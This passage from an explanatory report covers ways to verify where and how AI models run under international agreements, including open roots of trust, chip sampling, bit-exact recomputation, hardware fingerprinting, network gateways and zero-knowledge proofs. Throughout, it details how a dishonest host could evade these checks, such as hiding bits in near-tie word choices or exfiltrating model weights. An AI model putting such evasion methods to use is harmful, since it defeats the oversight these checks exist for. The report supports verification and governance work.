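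### Open designs for the root of trust

One remedy is to publish the design of the part that holds the keys and checks the first firmware to run. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open block that companies can build into a larger processor. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open chip designs until companies began to support projects like these. Some of the designs are now in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

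An open design lets China and the US examine the same circuits and outside researchers look for mistakes. A small root of trust is also much easier to study than a whole GPU. If both governments' experts approved the design, each government would have more reason to trust it than if it had only the manufacturer's denial.

But the verifier must still confirm that the chip uses the approved block. Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the rest. A GPU might contain a perfect copy of Caliptra while a secret circuit controls its memory. Inspectors would have to trace the connections between the root of trust and the parts it is supposed to protect. The designs of those parts would remain closed unless the manufacturer also disclosed them, at least to inspectors.

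Malicious firmware raises a similar problem. If the firmware that takes the first measurement is malicious, it can report the hash of the legitimate version instead of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally for only the first stage of the boot process.

### Inspecting a random sample

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors examine chip designs and check that a few randomly selected finished chips match them. It also recommends continuous monitoring of factories, which it describes as highly feasible within a year.

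A laboratory checks a finished chip by removing its layers one at a time, scanning each with an electron microscope and working out the circuits. Companies already do this to investigate faults and patent disputes. Inspectors need to check both that the chip matches the approved layout and that the layout matches the design the experts reviewed. Baker and colleagues list automatic comparison of a scanned layout with its design as an open research problem.

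If a share p of a large batch has altered circuits and inspectors take n chips at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 50 chips from a batch with 5% altered, this gives 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The result depends heavily on how many chips the cheat has altered. The last column uses Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 per H100 and excludes the cost of laboratory work.

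| Share altered | Chance that 50 chips miss them all | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Value of the destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1% | 61% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | $90 million |

These figures assume the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only 60% of them, the chance of missing the 5% rises from 8% to about 22%.

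Faster inspection costs more because it uses more chips. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest cutting a separate copy of the chip down to each layer and scanning all the copies at once. An alteration confined to one layer would then be visible only in the copies cut down to that layer. Inspectors would need 5,000 chips, worth $150 million, to look at every layer 50 times. Inspecting only the security components would be far cheaper but would miss changes elsewhere.

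The inspectors must also wait until the chips are made before choosing which ones to test, or the factory could prepare clean ones for them. Each side could commit to a secret random number and reveal it once the batch was finished, and the two numbers together would determine which serial numbers to test. The laboratory takes apart the chips it tests, so the data centre would have to use untested ones, which would need supervision until they arrived.

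Inspecting a sample of chips helps against a plan that needs thousands of altered chips, such as hidden training across a data centre. It's poor protection against forged certificates, because the forger may need only one altered chip, and inspecting 50 chips from a batch of 100,000 would miss it 99.95% of the time. It doesn't help against copied keys, because a chip looks the same whether or not the factory kept a copy of its key.

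### Keys from several parties

Several parties could each install part of a chip's secret, so that no single company knew all of it. The chip would combine the parts as

s = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃

where s₁ might come from NVIDIA, s₂ from an American inspector and s₃ from a Chinese one. As with the split message keys, someone missing one part would learn nothing about s. Each party would have to write its own part with its own equipment, because a single programming machine could record all three. The chip would also have to prevent anyone from reading the fuses afterwards, so this method depends on a sound design and an honest factory.

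The three parties should also sign the chip's certificate, and verifiers should require all three signatures. Otherwise, NVIDIA alone could certify a key from a laptop. If each party had a 5% chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance that all three would cheat would be 0.0125%. Independence matters more than the number of parties, though. Three American companies would add little protection against an order from the American government.

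The 2019 scheme by Abdullah and colleagues used a version of this idea, with keys from the auditor and the container's maker. Caliptra has a more limited option that lets the owner add random bits after delivery. In sealed computation the owner may be the suspect, so an inspector would have to add the bits instead.

Requiring three signatures would give each party a veto over production. Accepting any two would remove the veto but let two dishonest parties certify a false chip. The work would also be substantial, because a factory that made 4 million GPUs a year would produce about 11,000 a day, and every party would need staff and equipment there.

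NVIDIA has already burned the secret keys into existing GPUs, so inspectors cannot divide them. After a roll call at a data centre, however, inspectors could add their own certificates stating that each GPU's public key belongs to a device in a particular server. This would guard against certificates for chips that don't exist, but not against a copy of a genuine chip's key.

### Signatures from rival manufacturers

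A verifier could also require evidence from two devices whose makers are unlikely to cooperate. Intel and AMD are commercial rivals, but both are American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on vendors from one country. One of the devices could conceivably be Chinese, since Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips.

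A second signature adds little if the second device signs whatever the first one sends it, so each device has to observe something for itself. In sealed computation, the server's only network cable could, for example, run through two small gateways, one American and one Chinese. Both would block traffic when the session started. Each would record the nonce, the output's hash and the times on its own clock, then sign the record. A prompt could leave through the cable only if both gateways let it through, so a verifier would need to trust just one of them.

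The gateways would support the time claim and part of the isolation claim, and could separately answer location pings. They couldn't identify the GPU at the other end of the cable, so the chip claim would still depend on NVIDIA's key. They also couldn't detect messages sent through the power supply or determine which of the model's capabilities a session had used.

Using two devices also gives two manufacturers a chance to spy, so the prompt should stay encrypted as it passes through the gateways. Reliability would also fall slightly. If each gateway worked 99% of the time, about 98% of sessions would get both signatures.

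Baker and colleagues recommend separate devices partly because replacing insecure AI chips would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A gateway could be much simpler than a GPU, which would make it easier for both sides to agree on one open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Baker and colleagues also suggest physically limiting how much data such a device can send, so that the host doesn't have to trust its rival's hardware completely. Harack and colleagues expect that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments invest seriously in special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides can check.

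## Checks that do not depend on the chip's key

A host that has copied G-5521's key can sign anything as that chip, but the key doesn't help it fake the result of a calculation or hide traffic on a cable that inspectors control. A verifier can therefore repeat the computation, look for traces of the hardware in the output, record the traffic around the building, or ask for a mathematical proof. Each method may help show which model ran, what type of chip it ran on, which individual chip that was, or whether the host ran anything else.

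### Why the same model gives different numbers

The most direct check is to run the model again and compare the results, but the same model can give slightly different numbers on different machines. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. The second 4 is rounded away too, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

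A GPU splits a long sum into parts and then combines the partial results in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software and the number of requests in the batch. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1. An A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, returned about 0.99999994, and an H100 returned about 0.99999905.

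A language model performs billions of such operations, and the differences occasionally change a word. Wimbauer and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 38%. On an H100 with different software for one part of the model, "Yes" and "No" were equally likely. On an H100 with a different inference engine (the program that serves the model), the probability of "Yes" rose to 56%. With random sampling turned off, the model would answer "No" on the A100 and "Yes" on the H100 with the different inference engine.

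### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences, which look like random noise, are almost always repeatable. The experiments used two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without the settings that force repeatable results but slow the model down. The models included versions of Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs normally agreed in every bit when the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same.

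The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. For these models, groups of GPU threads added their results to the same memory cell in whatever order they finished, and that order varied from run to run. Changing one software component removed the problem for a Qwen model.

To make exact checking possible, a host would have to record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format it used
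- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all relevant software
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the batch size adds only one whole number per step. The verifier also needs the sampling settings if the model chooses words at random. The host can hash one set of the model's internal numbers, taken from the last layer at the end of a long text, instead of storing them all, because almost any earlier difference would change that hash. In sealed computation, the embassy could sign this hash alongside the hash of the answer.

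The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of an A100, H100, L40 or L40S. It exactly reproduced the main building blocks of Qwen3-4B in almost every test, and the complete model as run on an A100 for two short inputs. It failed mainly on the H100 with 100-token inputs, where NVIDIA's software used a proprietary routine that the program didn't model. In one layer operation there, 37.9% of the numbers differed.

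Imitating a GPU is slow, but an inspector can check a random sample. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 exchanges, each 6,000 tokens long, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If a host misreported 0.1% of its records, the sample would include at least one false record about 96% of the time. The raw arithmetic would keep about three large server CPUs busy for a day. Cankaya expects that imitating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as much computation, so about 30 CPUs is a more realistic minimum.

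Exact matching can also reveal some hidden work. Suppose a host declares a batch of 31 requests but secretly includes a 32nd. The GPU may then add numbers in a different order when processing all 32, which would change the hashes for the 31 declared requests. Exact matching might also detect a host that modified its inference software to make room for other work.

This check doesn't catch every extra request, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. Batch size also stopped making any difference when the model was processing a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the first one, so the check can show how many requests shared the batch but not what they were about. DeepSeek has also published software that gives the same result for any batch size, which makes recomputation easier but removes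 this evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require hosts to use software that preserves it.

A matching hash also does not show whether the host ran other jobs between batches or on another GPU. To find such jobs, an inspector would still have to account for the chip time.

Matching bits confirm the declared model and software and are evidence of the chip's type, but they don't identify G-5521, because another H100 would produce the same bits. The verifier also needs the weights and software, which Bricman wants to keep secret. The host would have to let a closed facility run the check, and both sides would have to trust that the facility is isolated.

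### Accepting small differences

A verifier can avoid some of the record-keeping by accepting results that are close enough. Allen and colleagues describe TAO, which sets error limits for each operation in a model by combining theoretical bounds on rounding errors with measurements from different GPUs. If two parties disagree about a result, they compare intermediate values until they find the operation where the values diverge. A binary search through a million operations takes about 20 comparisons. A referee then has to check only the disputed operation.

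Verde, another system in the survey, fixes the order of additions so that different GPUs produce identical bits. A verifier can then check the result on any supported hardware, but the result no longer contains evidence of which type of chip produced it.

A tolerant test misses more when the normal gap between machines is larger. Cankaya repeated work from one type of GPU on another and compared the effect of each change with that gap. If the ratio of the two is near 1, a verifier cannot distinguish the change from the difference in hardware.

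| Undeclared change | Ratio while reading the prompt | Ratio while generating text |
|---|---|---|
| A different method of compressing the weights to 4 bits | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Different software for attention, a central part of the model | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| A different batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |

A tolerant test could therefore catch the change of compression, and probably a host that served a compressed model instead of the full one, but it would be unlikely to catch an extra request in the batch.

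The tolerance also lets a dishonest host hide messages in its outputs. When two words are almost equally likely, the host can choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1, then blame the choice on rounding. Statistical tests such as DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) limit how much information a host can hide this way, but they don't reduce it to zero. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related test by Rinberg and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and estimates that the test leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token.

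A 300-token reply could leak only 30 bits. But 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This assumes that the host controls every output and that all the GPUs are busy. Exact recomputation would close this channel for the outputs it covers, because the host could no longer blame an unlikely word on rounding.

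### Guessing the chip from its answers

A customer without access to the host's records can still look for traces of the hardware in the model's answers. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024). In one, they adjusted pictures until an image model labelled them differently on two set-ups. For example, a model in a 16-bit format labelled one picture a frog, while the same model in an 8-bit format labelled it a plane. This method was unstable for language models.

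Their second method worked better on language models. They asked a model for lists of random words and recorded the 256 highest scores behind each generated word. They trained a classifier on the patterns of digits in those scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, they tested 18 combinations of three GPU types, two 16-bit number formats and three versions of the attention software. The classifier identified the correct combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes on combinations that used one of the number formats, but was right only 64–74% of the time on those that used the other.

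In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues rented cloud GPUs and queried the model through a standard interface. Their classifier distinguished 16 combinations with 99.1% accuracy. When they asked only whether the GPU was an L40 or an A40, accuracy was 98.5%.

These tests assumed that the customer knew the model and could run it on each candidate system beforehand. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar language models. In those tests, which covered number formats rather than GPU types, it was right between 22.7% and 60.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Batch size also changed the scores so much that each common size needed its own reference data.

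Many services show customers only the text. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore built a test that doesn't need the scores. It uses four kinds of prompts:

- Find an unusual string of characters in a passage.
- Answer a yes-or-no question.
- Find a number in a very long text.
- Repeat a sentence 100 times.

Small rounding differences can change the model's answer or the number of repetitions. A classifier trained on 30 combinations of four inference engines, six attention programs and three GPU types (the H100, A100 and L4) identified every component correctly with random sampling off, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. It was mostly matching answers to stored ones, because the 30 test systems were also the reference systems.

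Sampling made the test much less reliable. *Temperature* sets how much randomness the model uses when it chooses words. Guessing the GPU type would be right 33% of the time.

| Temperature | Average accuracy for GPU type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 58% |

The nonzero figures come from combining 50 answers to each prompt. When the customer trained the classifier at the wrong temperature, accuracy fell to 34–42%, barely better than guessing. The method also needs a copy of the host's system prompt and reference machines like the host's, which customers of a closed service usually can't get.

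Even a perfect test of this kind would identify only a chip's design. Manufacturing variation affects a chip's timing and the start-up pattern of its memory, but the circuits and software determine the order in which a working chip adds numbers. Cankaya found no difference between A100s from two cloud companies. The H100 and H200 also gave identical results in that experiment because their arithmetic units share a design, so an export inspector couldn't rely on these traces to tell them apart.

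A host can also imitate the trace. Cankaya's emulator can reproduce an H100's exact rounding on an ordinary processor, but slowly. By the figures above, a single 6,000-token exchange with a 100-billion-parameter model would take one large CPU at least 12 minutes, a delay that a customer timing the response would notice. A simpler trick would be to send the test prompts to one real H100 and serve everyone else from older chips, since a request to repeat the same sentence 100 times is easy to recognise.

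The host could also add a little noise to the model to hide the trace, which would change some close answers. The test is therefore more useful for catching a careless or mildly dishonest company than for inspecting a state.

### Recording the traffic around the cluster

A sealed session depends on the embassy's report that the workload had no outside contact. The April 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, would collect evidence outside the host's machines. Every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world would pass through a *Secure Gateway Device*. For outgoing traffic, it would work roughly as follows:

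1. The device overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as connection numbers that a sender normally chooses at random. The host and the inspectors generate the replacement numbers together, so neither can control them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who record when each one arrived.
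4. The host stores the original data. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the host sends the matching data to a closed facility, which checks them and reruns the work.

Neither side has to trust the other's processor, because passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of the signals. The host can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody altered the hashes. Each side can check the equipment with its own devices, which avoids much of the problem of trusting a chip's manufacturer.

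Such a record could support the seal on the Lisbon company's session. The gateway should have a hash of the encrypted prompt arriving at about 14:03:02 and another of the answer leaving at about 14:03:05. If the host had used a stolen CPU key to run a false embassy in another country, the prompt would never have entered the Lisbon cluster, and the host would have no matching record. If the prompt had entered and the host had then bought "hello" from a competitor, the gateway would also have recorded that exchange.

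The record would be clearest if the gateway covered only the sealed server. A cluster with 100,000 GPUs always has network traffic, so if the gateway covered the whole cluster, the inspectors would have to ask the host to explain all the traffic during those 0.85 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues allow for gateways at lower levels of the network, but these would require more devices. The gateway would also hold packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds, so its times would be slightly less exact than the embassy's.

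Storage would be affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that each send 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte message. The host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping tokens and compressing the data could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

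Grouping also protects customers' privacy, because short pieces of text are easy to guess from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens (words or pieces of words) in a month, so each hash should cover at least ten.

The proposal assumes that the inspectors will find every cable and watch the building for radios, signals in the power supply and people carrying disks. It also assumes that the host keeps all the data and that the closed facility can reproduce the outputs. Cankaya and colleagues don't try to limit secret messages sent into the cluster, because user prompts can contain almost anything.

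Some information could still leak. If the inspectors accept small differences in the outputs, a single GPU producing 2,000 tokens a second could hide about 200 bits a second in them. It would take 2.5 seconds to send a 500-bit prompt, but thousands of GPUs working together could send it almost instantly. An accomplice could then return the answer inside an ordinary-looking request. A host could also fake a hardware failure and use its timing as a signal. At the normal failure rate of a 200,000-GPU cluster, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

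Nobody had built the hardware when the proposal appeared. A simulation in Python handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Network companies already sell equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It will be harder to show that the hardware can withstand specialists who try to cheat.

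### Proofs that hide the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For an AI answer, the host first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then proves that the committed model gives output y for input x. Anyone can check the proof, usually with far less work than running the model.

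Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, gives an idea of how a quick check is possible. Suppose the host claims that

A × B = C

A verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and check whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), A(Br) and Cr are both (63, 143). If the host had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145). For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 64 billion multiplications, but this check takes only 48 million. The verifier must choose r after the host has committed to C, or the host could prepare an error that the check would miss. Zero-knowledge systems combine random checks like this one with methods for hiding the numbers.

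Checking a proof can be quick, but producing one takes a lot of computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) compares several existing systems. ZKML took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, while zkLLM took under 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion. A single pass over the finished text could cover a whole short answer. An H100 could generate 300 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model in about 2.3 seconds, so a 15-minute proof would take almost 400 times as long as the answer.

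These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU runs. They need exact arithmetic, so the host has to convert the model's floating-point numbers to a fixed number of digits. The converted model may occasionally output a different word, and the proof contains no rounding traces that would indicate the type of GPU.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for training that would check the GPU's real floating-point arithmetic. The host would commit to hashes of intermediate results during training, then prove randomly selected steps. They estimate that a usable prototype would take about three years, and 13 research and engineering problems remain open. They also estimate that the system would add about 2–10% to the cost of a large training run, counting only the cost during training. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training with existing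 methods at around 500,000 times.

Even a perfect proof that took little compute to produce could not identify the machine that did the work. The proof concerns a relationship between numbers, which is the same wherever they are computed. A host could run the model in one country, produce the proof in another and send both through a third. The host could add a chip's secret key to the statement being proved, but this would prove only that somebody knew the key, possibly someone who had stolen it.

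For the same reason, the training proposal needs evidence collected outside the host's control. Without it, the host could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place on its cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use network taps to tie the proof to messages that inspectors observed between the machines.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Claim it can support | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Maturity |
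|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | The declared model and software give this output; the numbers fit a type of chip | The recorded settings and the facility or emulator that repeats the work | Little for the host; about 30 CPUs for a day in Cankaya's example | Tests on several NVIDIA GPUs; emulation of one complete small model |
| Tolerant recomputation | The output is close to what the declared model gives | Limits measured on honest machines | One rerun for each sampled output | Research systems |
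| Hardware traces in answers | The answers fit a type of chip | Reference machines, and that the host doesn't treat test prompts differently | From about a hundred prompts to several thousand | Laboratory and cloud tests on open models |
| Network records | Which data entered and left a building, and when | That inspectors have found every connection | Up to €22.5 million in disks for a year's data from 100,000 GPUs, plus the gateways | Design and a slow software simulation |
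| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gives this output | The mathematics, the proof software and the commitment | Up to 15 minutes for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model | Working systems for small and medium models |

None of these methods identifies an individual chip. Physical inspection could partly make up for this. If inspectors had a register of every GPU in a building and a record of all the building's traffic, they could attribute an output to that group of GPUs without relying on the chips' keys, but they could not tell whether G-5521 or the GPU beside it produced the output.

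Sealed computation and exact recomputation work well together for a customer who suspects that the host ran a cheaper model than the one it declared. The seal limits where the work could have happened, and recomputation shows that the declared model produces the answer the customer received. If the host refused to let even a closed facility hold its weights, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the recomputation, but only for answers valuable enough to justify the wait.

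Network records are the best available protection against stolen keys, because they can contradict a certificate even when its signature is valid. They work much better with exact recomputation than with a tolerant test, which leaves a hidden channel in the outputs that a host could use to request help from another machine during the seal.

The same combination limits the value of secret training during a sealed session. In the earlier example, sending out the host's 60 gigabytes of updated weights through the hidden channel would take about 76 years with one GPU, or a little over three hours with a fully busy cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Exact matching would close that channel, so the host would have to carry the weights out of the building or find another route. The host could still use the new model inside the cluster, where a gateway at the outer boundary would not detect it.

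A host that colludes with its own customer is harder to catch, because an answer prepared on a cluster abroad with the same model, software and type of GPU will pass exact recomputation. The answer has to enter the building before the session, so the network record will contain it, but the host can hide it in an ordinary prompt or encrypt it. Inspectors would have to notice that the certified chip had spent too little time on the work. If the cluster abroad is undeclared, none of these methods will find it, because nobody has put a gateway on its cables or requested an answer from it.
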